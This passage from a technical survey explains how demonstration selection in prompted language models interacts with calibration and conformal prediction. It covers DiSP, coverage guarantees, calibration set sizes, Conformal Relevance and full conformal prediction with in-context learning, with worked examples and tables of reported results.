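4. For a new query, draw random sets until the judge accepts one, and run the language model with it. If the query seems to belong to the hardest level, or the judge accepts no set within a fixed number of tries, use a random set and flag the answer as risky.

If a fraction ρ of random demonstration sets works for a query, K draws contain at least one working set with probability 1 − (1 − ρ)ᴷ. For ρ = 0.2 and five draws, this probability is 67%, so there is often a working set for the judge to pick.

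On five classification tasks, DiSP averaged 77.6% with Llama 3 8B and 82.9% with Qwen2.5-7B. The best alternative, which retrieves examples that share words with the query, averaged 74.8% and 80.5%. DiSP's largest gain over the best alternative on a single task was 3.4 points, on TREC. The headline 23-fold speedup includes training time and is relative to the slowest competitor, SeDPO. By the same measure, DiSP was twice as fast as the fastest learned method. At test time, it selected and ran prompts four to six times faster than the learned methods.

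DiSP flagged only 2.2% of queries as risky, and 88.3% of those belonged to the hardest level, where almost every random set fails. About 17% of all queries were at that level, averaged over models and tasks, so the flags caught only about one in nine of them. The lack of a flag is therefore weak evidence that an answer is safe. The judges also transfer imperfectly across tasks: for the second-easiest level with Llama, accuracy fell from 65.7% to 60.5% when one judge learned from all five tasks instead of each task having its own.

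### Confidence after selection

Of the studies in this section, only Dhar and colleagues measured ECE, for both random and similar demonstrations. The others report accuracy or similar task scores. Two of them also give perplexities for correct answers, but Kweon and colleagues give them only for the herbivore question. Three demonstrations reduced perplexity on that question from 2.87 to 1.37, so the average probability per token of the correct answer rose from 0.35 to 0.73. Wang, Yang and colleagues leave better calibration of DiSP's judges to future work.

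Calibration should be tested separately because choosing the most confident prompt can cause miscalibration, even if every candidate prompt is calibrated. Suppose one prompt gives "Positive" a probability of 0.9 for a review and another gives "Negative" 0.8. The entropy rule selects the first prompt, so the prediction is "Positive" with a confidence of 0.9. If both labels are equally common and the two predictions rest on independent evidence, the combined odds of "Positive" are 9 × ¼ = 2.25 to 1, or a probability of 0.69. If the second prompt had instead given "Positive" 0.8, the combined probability would be 0.97, and 0.9 would be too low. Real prompts share the same test input, so their evidence overlaps and the errors would be smaller. A recalibration method should still be fitted on prompts chosen by the same rule, since one fitted on randomly chosen prompts would miss this effect.

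## Prediction sets with guaranteed coverage for prompted language models

Recalibrating a model from its demonstrations usually brings confidence closer to accuracy, but without a guarantee. Conformal prediction provides one by returning a prediction set, such as {"Positive"} or {"Positive", "Negative"}, instead of a single answer. The user chooses in advance how often the set should contain the true answer (the coverage), for example 90% of the time. The guarantee holds even when the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, although the sets may then be too large to be useful.

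### From scores to prediction sets

Split conformal prediction, the most widely used version, needs a trained model and a calibration set of n labelled examples that the user sets aside to fix a threshold. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe it in four steps:

1. Choose a score s(x, y) that is high when label y fits input x badly. A common choice is 1 − p(y | x), where p(y | x) is the model's probability for the label.
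2. Calculate the score of the true label for every calibration example.
3. Sort these scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold q, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up and α is the error rate the user accepts.
4. For a new input, return every label whose score is at most q.

For example, suppose the model's probabilities for the true answers to nine calibration questions are 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.15. For 90% coverage, k = 10 × 0.9 = 9, so the threshold is the largest score, 1 − 0.15 = 0.85. The set for a new question includes every option with a probability of at least 0.15. If the four options have probabilities 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, the set contains the first two.

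The proof only has to count ranks. If the calibration examples and the new example are exchangeable, the score of the new example's true label is equally likely to be the smallest, the second smallest or any other of the n + 1 scores. The set contains the true label exactly when this score is among the k smallest, so, without ties,

1 − α ≤ P(the set contains the true label) = k / (n + 1) ≤ 1 − α + 1 / (n + 1)

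Ties can only raise the coverage. The argument doesn't depend on how good the model is, because a bad model has high scores on the calibration examples too, which raises the threshold.

The coverage guarantee holds for any score, but the quality of the scores determines the size of the sets. If the probabilities contain no information about the answer to a four-option question, 90% coverage requires sets with an average of 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 options. The problem grows with the number of candidates. Kotla and Kotla (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, built sets for the next token of Gemma-2B, which has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. Coverage was 91.2%, but the average set contained 847 tokens. Removing rarely used tokens and lowering the temperature to 0.1 reduced the average to 4.3 tokens, with 89.7% coverage. At a temperature of 0.05, coverage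 was only 72.3%. Such a drop should not happen if the threshold is recalculated for each temperature, so the results for the small sets are weaker evidence than those for the large ones.

### How many calibration examples are enough

With 100 calibration examples and a target of 90%, (n + 1)(1 − α) is 90.9, so the threshold is the 91st smallest score and the average coverage is 91/101, or 90.1%. With eight examples, the formula gives 8.1, which rounds up to 9. There is no ninth score, so the set has to contain every label. Nine examples are the minimum for 90% coverage, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%. A user with eight labeled examples could use all of them for calibration, leaving none for demonstrations, and the sets would still contain every label.

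Nine examples are enough for the guarantee but not for reliable coverage. The 90% is an average over all possible calibration sets, but the user draws only one and keeps its threshold. If the examples are independent draws and no scores tie, the coverage with that threshold follows a beta distribution. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the variance as α(1 − α)/(n + 2), which for 100 examples means a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. The table shows how the distribution changes with calibration set size when the target is 90%.

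| Calibration examples | Threshold | Average coverage | Standard deviation (points) | Chance that coverage is below 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | none, every label included | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | largest score | 90.0% | 9.0 | 23% |
| 50 | 46th smallest | 90.2% | 4.1 | 11% |
| 100 | 91st smallest | 90.1% | 3.0 | 5.5% |
| 1,000 | 901st smallest | 90.0% | 0.9 | almost 0 |

Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 calibration examples, which usually keep coverage between 88% and 92%. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the standard guarantee fixes only the mean coverage across calibration sets, while the lower tail of the distribution shows how often a calibration set gives low coverage. Choosing a higher threshold makes low coverage less likely but the prediction sets larger. With 100 examples, using the 96th smallest score as the threshold keeps coverage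 at or above 90% for about 98% of calibration sets. With fewer than 29 examples, even the largest score cannot give 95% certainty of reaching 90% coverage.

The guaranteed coverage is also an average over inputs. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population in which 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B. Sets that always contain the true label for group A and never for group B have 90% coverage. No method can guarantee coverage for every input without further assumptions, but setting a separate threshold for each group guarantees coverage within each group. Thresholds can also be set separately for each label, but every label then needs at least nine calibration examples. On the 60-label task of recognising what a user wants from an assistant, that means at least 540 examples.

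### Where the demonstrations may come from

The rank argument requires exchangeable scores, and a prompted model's scores depend on its demonstrations. Applying one fixed function to exchangeable examples gives exchangeable scores, so the argument still holds if the score remains a fixed function once the demonstrations are in the prompt. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) work through the main cases in *Unifying Conformal Language Tasks with In-Context Ensembles*.

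The simplest way to keep the coverage guarantee is to use a fixed prompt. The user takes the demonstrations from outside the calibration and test data and puts them in every prompt in the same order. Each example's score then depends only on that example, so the guarantee holds. The model's output can depend on the order of the demonstrations, because that order never changes between calibration and test.

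Retrieving different demonstrations for each query also keeps the guarantee if they come from a separate pool. The prompts differ, but the rule that produces them does not. Given the pool, an input determines its demonstrations, and these determine the scores of its labels. In symbols, with Π for the pool,

P(covered | Π) ≥ 1 − α for every pool, so P(covered) = E[P(covered | Π)] ≥ 1 − α

The rule for choosing demonstrations and the pool they come from must be the same in calibration and in use. If a system adds newly labelled queries to its pool after calibration, later inputs have better or worse neighbours than the calibration examples had, and the threshold may no longer fit.

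Taking demonstrations from the calibration set can break the guarantee. Suppose each prompt uses the most similar labelled example from the calibration set as its demonstration. For a calibration example, that is the example itself, so the prompt contains the answer, and the model may give the true label a probability of 0.99. The threshold would be about 0.01, and a new input's set would include only labels with a probability of at least 0.99. If the true label reaches that probability on only 40% of new inputs, coverage is 40% instead of 90%.

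Excluding each calibration example from its own prompt stops the model from copying that example's label, but the proof of coverage still doesn't hold. With 100 calibration examples, each one has 99 possible demonstrations, while a new input has 100. The difference may be negligible in practice, but it means the new input's score is no longer exchangeable with the others, as the proof requires. Full conformal prediction fixes this by adding the new input to the labelled examples, with each candidate label in turn, so that every example has 100 possible demonstrations.

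Using the calibration set to choose the prompt can also break the coverage guarantee, though less obviously. Suppose a user tries 20 equally good sets of demonstrations on the same 100 calibration examples and keeps the one with the smallest prediction sets. That choice favours thresholds that are too low by chance. If the scores varied independently between prompts, the lowest of the 20 thresholds would typically give about 84% coverage. Real prompts share the same questions, so the loss of coverage would be smaller, but searches for good demonstrations or orderings still need separate labelled examples.

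As long as demonstrations come from a permitted source, bad ones enlarge the prediction sets without lowering coverage. In the earlier example of a prompt biased towards "Positive", the true label has a probability of 0.4 for every negative review and 0.8 for every positive one, so the scores are 0.6 and 0.2. If the calibration set is balanced, the threshold is 0.6, and the sets include every label with a probability of at least 0.4. Negative reviews get both labels and positive reviews get one, an average of 1.5 labels per review. After correction with a content-free input, the true labels have probabilities of 0.61 and 0.63, and every review gets only its correct label. Ties in the scores make coverage 100% in both cases. The correction reduced the average set size from 1.5 to 1, although it barely improved calibration in this example.

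### Early tests on multiple-choice questions

Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering*, tested the method on LLaMA-13B with 16 subjects from MMLU, a collection of four-option exam questions. Each prompt contained one demonstration, a question written by GPT-4, and they averaged the probabilities over ten such prompts per subject. The demonstrations were separate from the test questions and the same for all of them, so this was a fixed prompt in the sense above. They used half of each subject's questions, at least 50, for calibration and averaged the results over 100 random splits.

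All subjects reached the target coverage, but the sets were often nearly as large as possible:

| Subject | Average set size, 90% target | Average set size, 80% target |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Computer security | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| Clinical knowledge | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| College chemistry | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Formal logic | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Calculated for uninformative probabilities | 3.6 | 3.2 |

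On college chemistry and formal logic, the sets were no smaller than uninformative probabilities would have produced. The model's confidence was fairly well calibrated, with an ECE between 1% and 7% depending on the subject, so the sets were large mainly because the model's accuracy was low. Within each subject, the model's top answer was more often right when the set was small, so set size could help decide which questions to send to a human.

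The same study found that coverage can fall short of 90% when the data are not exchangeable. A threshold calibrated on high-school computer science gave only about 83% coverage on business ethics. Transfers between similar subjects, such as anatomy and clinical knowledge, came closer to 90%.

*Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2024) is a larger comparison of nine open model families on five tasks with 10,000 questions each. The prompts contained one to five demonstrations, and half of the questions were used for calibration. Each question had six options, two of which, "I don't know" and "None of the above", were never correct. Average coverage over the five tasks was above 90% for every model with 6 to 14 billion weights.

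Their main conclusion is that a more accurate model can be less certain, as measured by set size. They give four examples, but their reported sizes are averages over two different scores. One is the score used so far, 1 − p. The other adds up the probabilities from the most likely option down to the option being scored, and usually produces larger sets. Separating the two changes the picture:

| Task | Models compared | Accuracy | Set size, both scores averaged | Set size, 1 − p only |
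|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU) | Qwen-7B, Llama-2-7B | 55.2%, 45.6% | 3.26, 3.20 | 2.82, 3.05 |
| How a description continues (HellaSwag) | Qwen-14B, Yi-6B | 91.0%, 76.5% | 2.02, 1.88 | 1.01, 1.53 |
| Replies in a dialogue | InternLM-7B, MPT-7B | 43.7%, 24.4% | 3.63, 3.59 | 3.54, 3.62 |
| Summaries of news articles | InternLM-7B, Falcon-7B | 34.4%, 24.7% | 4.47, 3.92 | 4.43, 3.93 |

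With the 1 − p score alone, the more accurate model has the smaller sets in three of the four examples. On HellaSwag, the cumulative score gave Qwen-14B sets averaging 3.03 options, but with 99.2% coverage, far above the 90% target. Coverage was probably this high because Ye and colleagues filled empty sets with the top option, which for this model was usually right. A set can be empty because even a correct answer with a probability of 0.99 has a cumulative score of 0.99, which can exceed the threshold. Set sizes are only comparable at similar coverage, so this example is weak evidence about the model's uncertainty.

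The summarisation example still holds, because InternLM's sets contained more than four options on average and so must often have included at least one of the two options that were never correct. A model can therefore pick the right answer more often than another model even though it is worse at ruling out wrong ones.

Ye and colleagues also tested GPT-4, estimating its probabilities from 50 sampled answers per question. On the exam questions, its prediction sets averaged 1.65 options, with 90.4% coverage, and its accuracy was 81.8%. *Prune 'n Predict* (2025) uses such sets to help the model answer. It removes the options outside the set and asks the question again. The second answer can be right only if the set contains the true option, so final accuracy cannot exceed the first set's coverage.

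Open questions have no fixed list of options, so Ye and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each TriviaQA question and built the prediction sets from these. Coverage was below the 90% target for all seven models, ranging from 76.5% for Falcon-7B to 88.9% for Qwen-72B. A set cannot contain a correct answer if none was sampled. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, therefore first estimate the lowest achievable error rate. If all the sampled answers are wrong for 15 of 100 calibration questions, no threshold can bring the error rate much below 15%, and a user who wants a lower rate must draw more samples or use a better model.

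### Conformal Relevance

Huang and colleagues apply conformal prediction to tasks that extract part of a document, such as the sentences that support an answer or the personal data in a medical note. Their method, Conformal Relevance, returns a set of sentences. It uses demonstrations in place of a hand-written description of what is relevant. Each demonstration is a document with some sentences marked as relevant or irrelevant.

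No single rule for choosing these demonstrations is likely to suit every task, so the method averages four. One rule takes the pool document most similar to the new one and adds others that differ from it. Another looks for variety in what distinguishes relevant from irrelevant sentences. A third retrieves documents that share words with the new one, and the last chooses at random. The procedure is:

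1. Choose two demonstrations with each rule, and run the language model once per rule to give every sentence in the document a relevance between 0 and 1.
2. Average the four values for each sentence.
3. For every calibration document, find the highest cut-off that would keep at least a share β of its relevant sentences.
4. Sort these cut-offs and take the one at position α(n + 1), rounded down, counting from the smallest. In a new document, keep every sentence whose average relevance is at least this value.

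The count starts from the smallest value because high relevance is good, whereas a high score in the earlier examples was bad. With 100 calibration documents and α = 0.2, the threshold is the 20th smallest cut-off. If β is 0.8, the method keeps at least 80% of the relevant sentences in at least 80% of documents on average. Coverage here is the share of documents in which the method keeps at least that proportion of the relevant sentences.

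The guarantee still holds because the pool is separate from the calibration and test documents and the average is a fixed function of the four values. Building a set with each rule and taking a majority vote would guarantee only 1 − 2α coverage. The guarantee could also fail if the user fitted the weights of the average on the calibration set.

### When averaging helps

If the method must keep every relevant sentence (β = 1), a document's cut-off equals the relevance of its lowest-rated relevant sentence, which Huang and colleagues call the floor. A higher floor allows a higher threshold, and so a shorter set, as long as the irrelevant sentences do not rise with it. They illustrate the effect with three relevant sentences:

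| Relevant sentence | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| Floor | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.60 |

The average has a higher floor than either rule because the rules underrate different sentences. Huang and colleagues measure this with complementarity, the lowest sum of the two ratings minus the sum of the two floors:

Comp = min over relevant sentences of [R₁ + R₂] − (floor₁ + floor₂)

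Here it is 1.2 − 0.9 = 0.3. The floor of the average is half the sum of the two floors and Comp, or ½ × (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.3) = 0.60. It is higher than the better single floor exactly when

Comp > higher floor − lower floor

In the example, 0.3 is greater than 0.1. If rule 2 had also given sentence B 0.4, Comp and the difference between the floors would both be zero, and averaging would not have helped.

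The possible gain shrinks with each added rule. Going from K rules to K + 1 raises the floor by at most (1 − floor)/(K + 1), so a third rule could raise a floor of 0.60 by no more than 0.13. In the experiments, adding a fourth rule improved results less than adding a third on every dataset.

Huang and colleagues found that on real documents the condition agreed with an actual rise in the floor in more than 99% of cases, and they attribute the rest to rounding. This only confirms the calculation, because the condition follows from the definitions by algebra. The condition does not account for irrelevant sentences. Averaging tends to help with these too, since the highest average rating among them cannot exceed the mean of their highest ratings under each rule. But only tests on whole documents can show whether the sets become shorter.

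### Results on seven datasets

The main experiments used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with the same settings for all tasks. Huang and colleagues measured ranking quality by mean average precision. For each relevant sentence, they computed the share of relevant sentences among those ranked at or above it, then averaged these shares within each document and across documents. If a document's two relevant sentences rank first and fourth, its average precision is (1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75. The last column of the table gives the share of sentences removed at α = 0.2 and β = 0.8.

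| Dataset and task | Precision: hand-written prompt | Precision: best single rule | Precision: four rules | Sentences removed: hand-written prompt, four rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECTSum (summarising earnings calls) | 0.350 | 0.469 | 0.516 | 27%, 36% |
| Evidence Inference (evidence in clinical trials) | 0.206 | 0.213 | 0.304 | 76%, 80% |
| HotpotQA (facts that support an answer) | 0.749 | 0.749 | 0.839 | 72%, 87% |
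| PhysioNet (personal data in medical notes) | 0.764 | 0.795 | 0.879 | 72%, 82% |
| PUMA (perspectives in medical discussions) | 0.648 | 0.777 | 0.814 | 30%, 52% |
| SubSumE (summarising Wikipedia by topic) | 0.289 | 0.373 | 0.464 | 23%, 77% |
| ContractNLI (clauses in confidentiality agreements) | 0.718 | 0.733 | 0.828 | 85%, 94% |

Precision was 12% to 59% higher, in relative terms, than with the hand-written prompts. The four rules together also beat the best single rule on every dataset, even though Huang and colleagues picked that rule and its number of demonstrations after seeing the results. Each rule was the best on at least one dataset: choosing demonstrations at random worked best on the medical notes, and choosing them by shared words worked best on the Wikipedia articles. A Wikipedia article of average length has 461 sentences, of which the hand-written prompt would leave about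 356 to read and the four rules about 107.

The advantage is less consistent at stricter targets. At α = 0.05, the hand-written prompt removed 31% of the sentences in the clinical-trial reports, while the four rules removed only 17%. A longer description of the task restored the advantage.

Average coverage stayed within one percentage point of the target on all seven datasets, for targets from 50% to 95%, as the theory predicts. These averages come from 400 random splits, each with 100 calibration documents. Coverage with a single calibration set varies more, with a standard deviation of about 4 points for 100 documents at a target of 80%.

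Two or three demonstrations per rule usually gave the best precision, but the differences were small. On SubSumE, precision was 0.439 with one demonstration per rule, 0.464 with two and 0.460 with eight. Eight did worse than two on six of the seven datasets. Giving all eight demonstrations to a single rule also did worse than spreading them over four rules.

Huang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the different weaknesses of the four rules, but their comparisons suggest that averaging several runs explains a good part of it. When they ran the hand-written prompt four times at different temperatures and averaged the ratings, precision on the contracts rose from 0.718 to 0.818, close to the 0.828 reached with the four rules. On the medical discussions it rose only from 0.648 to 0.663, while the four rules reached 0.814. They also ran single rules at four temperatures on four datasets,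 and on three of these the best combination of runs from one rule did as well as the four rules together. The clearest benefit of combining rules may therefore be that the user doesn't have to know which one suits the task.

The method also outperformed both alternatives with a newer model, GPT-5.6-terra, in tests on 500 documents from each dataset. On the four datasets with detailed results, its advantage over the best single rule was 0.018 to 0.040, compared with 0.036 to 0.090 for Gemini. Averaging may therefore help less with better models.

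Prompts with demonstrations sometimes still needed a task description. Removing the one-line description from the standard prompt changed precision by at most 0.04 on six datasets. On the medical notes, however, precision fell from 0.879 to 0.549, probably because two examples cannot show everything that counts as personal data under privacy rules.

The method calls the language model four times per document instead of once. It also needs 150 to 440 labelled documents, 50 to 340 for the pool and 100 for the calibration set, even though each prompt contains only two demonstrations.

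## Using the demonstrations as conformal calibration data

Split conformal prediction with a 90% target needs at least nine calibration examples, so a user with twenty labelled examples has at most eleven left for the prompt. With only nine calibration examples, the threshold is the largest of their scores, so one unusually hard example can enlarge every prediction set. Full conformal prediction avoids dividing the data by using every labelled example for both fitting and calibration.

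### Trying every candidate label

Full conformal prediction tests each candidate label by provisionally treating it as correct. It adds the test input, with that label, to the n labelled examples, fits a model to all n + 1, and scores each example by how badly its label fits. If the candidate is the true label, the new example is exchangeable with the others, so its score is equally likely to have any rank. A candidate with one of the highest scores is therefore suspect. Writing sᵢ(y) for the score of example i when the candidate label is y, the method keeps y if

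(number of the n + 1 examples with sᵢ(y) ≥ sₙ₊₁(y)) > α(n + 1)

The count includes the candidate's own score. The resulting sets contain the true label with probability at least 1 − α, the same guarantee as in split conformal prediction.

The usual objection to full conformal prediction is that it takes too much computation, because it fits a new model for every candidate label of every test input. With 60 labels and 1,000 test inputs, it fits 60,000 models, while split conformal prediction fits one.

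In-context learning removes the fitting. A model takes account of a candidate label as soon as the label is in its prompt, so trying one takes a forward pass (a single run of the model) instead of retraining. For a prompted model, the procedure could be:

1. Add the test input, with candidate label y, to the n demonstrations.
2. Take each of the n + 1 examples in turn, put the other n in the prompt, and record the score 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the example's label.
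3. Count the scores that are at least as high as the candidate's, including its own.
4. Keep y if the count is greater than α(n + 1), and repeat for the other candidates.

The guarantee would also hold if each example stayed in its own prompt. But a model can copy a label from the prompt, and then even wrong candidates would have low scores.

For example, suppose a user has four labelled film reviews, wants 80% coverage, and tests both labels for a new review:

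| Example | Score if the new review is "Positive" | Score if the new review is "Negative" |
|---|---|---|
| Review 1 (positive) | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Review 2 (positive) | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Review 3 (negative) | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Review 4 (negative) | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| New review | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Scores at least as high as the new review's | 1 | 4 |

A label needs a count above 0.2 × 5 = 1, so the set is {"Negative"}. Split conformal prediction would need all four reviews for calibration at this target, leaving none for the prompt. Full conformal prediction needs just as many labelled examples. With a 90% target and four reviews, a label needs a count above only 0.5, and every candidate passes because the count includes its own score. The minimum for 90% coverage is still nine labelled examples, but all nine can also serve as demonstrations.

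The example takes nine runs of the model, four for each of the two candidate labels and only one for the new review, because its prompt is the same for both labels. With 19 demonstrations and 60 labels, a single test input would take 1,141 runs.

### When the model depends on the order

The argument about ranks requires a score that treats all n + 1 examples alike. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* states this as a symmetry condition, under which reordering the data must not change the scores. Split conformal prediction meets the condition automatically because it fits the model on separate data, as *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) explains. Full conformal prediction does not meet it automatically, because the examples being compared are also in the prompt.

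Ordinary language models violate the condition. In *PEARL*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) attacked LLaMA-3 by changing only the order of the demonstrations, with a success rate of nearly 80%.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that a prompt contains 19 demonstrations and the candidate pair, and the model predicts the label of each of these twenty examples. It copies each label from the prompt with a probability of 0.99, except the first example's label, which it fails to retrieve and gives 0.7. If the candidate pair always comes first, even the true label has the highest nonconformity score of the twenty, so the method always excludes it and coverage is zero. If the candidate pair always comes last, the method includes every label, so the prediction sets are useless. The scores are not exchangeable in either case, even though the data are. Leaving each example out of its own prompt would stop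 the copying, but the scores could still depend on the candidate pair's position in the other prompts.

One remedy is an order-invariant model. *Set-LLM* (2025) replaces a standard language model's position encodings and causal mask with versions that ignore the order of the items in a set. Position encodings are numbers that mark where each token stands, and the causal mask lets each token draw only on earlier ones. Both must be replaced because a model without position encodings can still reconstruct the order from the mask. The paper proves that the output is then identical for every order, and tests the design on five base models and four multiple-choice datasets.

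Some earlier designs process each item separately. According to *RoToR* (2025), this prevents the model from relating the items to each other, so the result is close to averaging predictions made from one item at a time. If the items were demonstrations, the model could not learn anything by comparing them. All these designs also need access to the model's internals, which users of commercial models do not have.

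Another remedy is to keep the model and make the score symmetric. Averaging over every order would do this, but 19 demonstrations have about 10¹⁷ orders, and shuffling takes far less computation. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) notes that randomly permuting the data before fitting restores symmetry, but warns that this can make the model much less accurate if the order carries information, as in a time series. The order of demonstrations is usually arbitrary, so a user loses little by shuffling them. The shuffle must include the candidate pair, so that every example has the same chance of each position.

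For a randomised method, symmetry only has to hold in distribution, a condition that *Full Conformal Prediction under Stochastic Non-Conformity Measure* (2026) traces through several earlier works. One random order per prompt is therefore enough for the guarantee, although the same test input can get different prediction sets when the method is repeated. Averaging each score over five random orders makes the sets more stable, but with 19 demonstrations and two labels it raises the number of model runs from 39 to 195.

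In principle, the guarantee does not need a symmetric score. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) describes conformal prediction as a permutation test, which compares the score of the last example in the actual order with the score of the last example in every possible order. This test is valid if the data are exchangeable. The paper calls symmetry a computational device because it reduces the number of comparisons. With twenty examples, a symmetric score requires twenty comparisons instead of about 2.4 × 10¹⁸.

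### Tests on small transformers

The two studies that implemented the in-context version trained their own order-invariant transformers. Huang, Rossi and colleagues (2025) used synthetic linear regression in *From predictions to confidence intervals*, where each prompt contains noisy examples of a different linear function. Their model used a simplified form of attention and no causal mask. They compared its coverage and the computation it required with split conformal prediction and with conformal methods based on ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights. Ridge regression is a strong baseline here because it suits linear data and takes little computation to refit.

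Any method that satisfies the assumptions will reach the target coverage, so coverage alone cannot show whether using all the labels helps. The benefit of not setting labels aside should appear as narrower intervals or smaller prediction sets.

Deng, Park and colleagues (2025) measured set size as well as coverage in *Optimizing In-Context Learning for Efficient Full Conformal Prediction*. Their transformer takes each of the n + 1 examples twice, once with its label and once without. An attention mask lets each unlabelled copy attend to all the labelled copies but not to the other unlabelled ones. One forward pass per candidate label then gives all n + 1 scores, and the order of the examples has no effect.

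They also changed the training objective. Models trained only to predict labels often give large sets, so Deng and colleagues trained theirs on many tasks to minimise

average set size + λ × (share of sets that miss the true label)

Both terms depend on yes-or-no decisions about which labels to include. Gradient descent cannot optimise these decisions directly, so the researchers replaced them with smooth approximations. The guarantee still holds with the different objective because training uses other tasks and the finished model treats all examples of a new task alike. The objective may help partly because each example's context contains a labelled copy of that example. A model trained in the ordinary way could copy the label from it and give wrong candidates low scores.

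The tests used 19 labelled examples and a 90% coverage target. The split methods used ten examples for context or training and nine for calibration. In the first test, a receiver had to identify which of four symbols a distorted radio signal carried. In the second, the task was to distinguish two classes of small photographs that were absent from training. Coverage on the radio task was around 90% for every method, and full conformal prediction gave smaller sets than the split version on both tasks.

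| Task | Possible labels | Average set size, ordinary training | Average set size, trained for small sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio symbols | 4 | 1.31 | 1.22 |
| Photographs | 2 | 1.16 | 1.09 |

The figures for ordinary training are calculated from the reported reductions of 7.0% and 5.7%. Full conformal prediction took about 2.9 milliseconds per radio signal with the in-context model, compared with about 60 milliseconds for a network that adapted its weights to each candidate label. Split conformal prediction with the in-context model took about 2.8 milliseconds, so using all the labels took almost no extra time.

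These models differ greatly from commercial language models. The radio model had six layers and was trained on 256 tasks of the same kind as the test tasks, and each example was a single token. A commercial model reads text in order, its users cannot change its attention mask, and it has to run separately for each score. A user could still apply the shuffled version to such a model and keep the guarantee, but results from small, specially trained transformers do not show how large the prediction sets would be.

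If the answer is a number, there is no finite list of candidates to try. *Predictive Inference Is Really Free with In-Context Learning*, by Mukherjee, Antonov and colleagues, uses a related method that doesn't need one, the jackknife+. It leaves out each example in turn, uses the remaining examples to predict the answers for both the omitted example and the test input, and combines the error on the omitted example with the test prediction. In-context learning again replaces refitting. On synthetic data from five classes of functions, the coverage and width of the intervals were comparable to or better than those of the ordinary jackknife+. The guarantee requires the model to be stable, meaning that its predictions change little when one example is removed.

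Models pretrained on tables are closer to practical use. *Conformal Prediction and Conditional Coverage for Tabular Foundation Models* (Park, Park and Chang, 2026) studied TabPFN and TabICL, transformers that predict a numerical column from labelled rows in their context. The models' predicted distributions were not reliable enough to use directly. In one synthetic example, a region had to contain about 96.8% of TabPFN's predicted probability to cover 95% of the true values.

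With a fixed number of labels, holding some back for split calibration gave more accurate coverage than using all of them as context. Moving more labels from context to calibration could improve coverage further while making the predictions worse. Full conformal prediction might avoid this trade-off, but the study tested only the split version.

### Transformers that predict their own variance

A transformer can also learn to state its uncertainty directly, without a calibration step. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification*, trained models on noisy linear functions to output both a prediction ŷ and a standard deviation σ̂. The training loss for a true value y was

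log σ̂ + (y − ŷ)² / (2σ̂²)

A smaller σ̂ lowers the first term but increases the second term's penalty for errors. The average loss is lowest when σ̂² equals the expected squared error. For the best possible predictor, that error is the sum of an aleatoric part and an epistemic part that shrinks as the prompt gains examples.

On tasks like those in training, the models' estimates were close to the best possible. Liu, Cai and colleagues then tested them on tasks with average noise levels of about 0.5, 2 and 4, compared with about 1 in training. A Bayesian predictor that started out expecting the training noise level moved to the correct level as it saw more examples. The transformers deviated from this predictor when the change in noise was large, though less so after training on 65,536 tasks than on 4,096. Near-optimal results on familiar tasks therefore do not show that a model performs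 Bayesian inference.

Prompt length caused a similar problem. Among models trained on prompts of up to 44 examples, those with position encodings estimated their uncertainty much less accurately on longer prompts, while those without stayed close to the optimum.

A wrong variance estimate gives wrong coverage. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4 but the model predicts 2, an interval of ŷ ± 1.64σ̂ that should contain 90% of values will contain about 59%, even if ŷ equals the true mean. Conformal prediction would widen the interval because the errors on the labelled examples would also be large. The variance model needs only one forward pass, but its reliability depends on how closely the new task resembles those in training.

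### Borrowing labels from related tasks

Full conformal prediction still needs enough labels from the task itself. Fisch, Schuster and colleagues (2021), in *Few-shot Conformal Prediction with Auxiliary Tasks*, reduce this need with labelled data from similar tasks, such as telling apart other kinds of animals. Their method divides these tasks into training tasks and calibration tasks:

1. On the training tasks, train a few-shot classifier. For images, a label's score is the distance between the embedding of the test image and the average embedding of the class's labelled images.
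2. Train a second network to predict the right threshold for a task from its few labelled examples, each scored with the help of the others.
3. On the calibration tasks, find the smallest correction λ that satisfies the condition below.
4. For the new task, predict a threshold from its few labels, add λ, and return every label whose score is no higher than the result.

The correction must satisfy

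(1 / (T + 1)) Σᵢ Fᵢ(qᵢ + λ) ≥ 1 − α

where T is the number of calibration tasks, qᵢ is the predicted threshold for task i, and Fᵢ gives the share of true labels in task i with scores up to that value. With 19 calibration tasks and a 90% target, the shares must add up to at least 18, an average of 94.7%. Whole tasks play the role that single examples play in split conformal prediction. CalibFormer also learns from other tasks, but it has no calibration tasks and so no guarantee.

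Fisch and colleagues compared the method with full conformal prediction on problems with ten classes and 16 labelled examples per class. Both methods used scores learned from the auxiliary tasks, so they differed only in how they set the threshold.

| Task | Target | Full conformal: coverage, set size | Auxiliary tasks: coverage, set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 95% | 100%, 10.00 | 95%, 3.80 |
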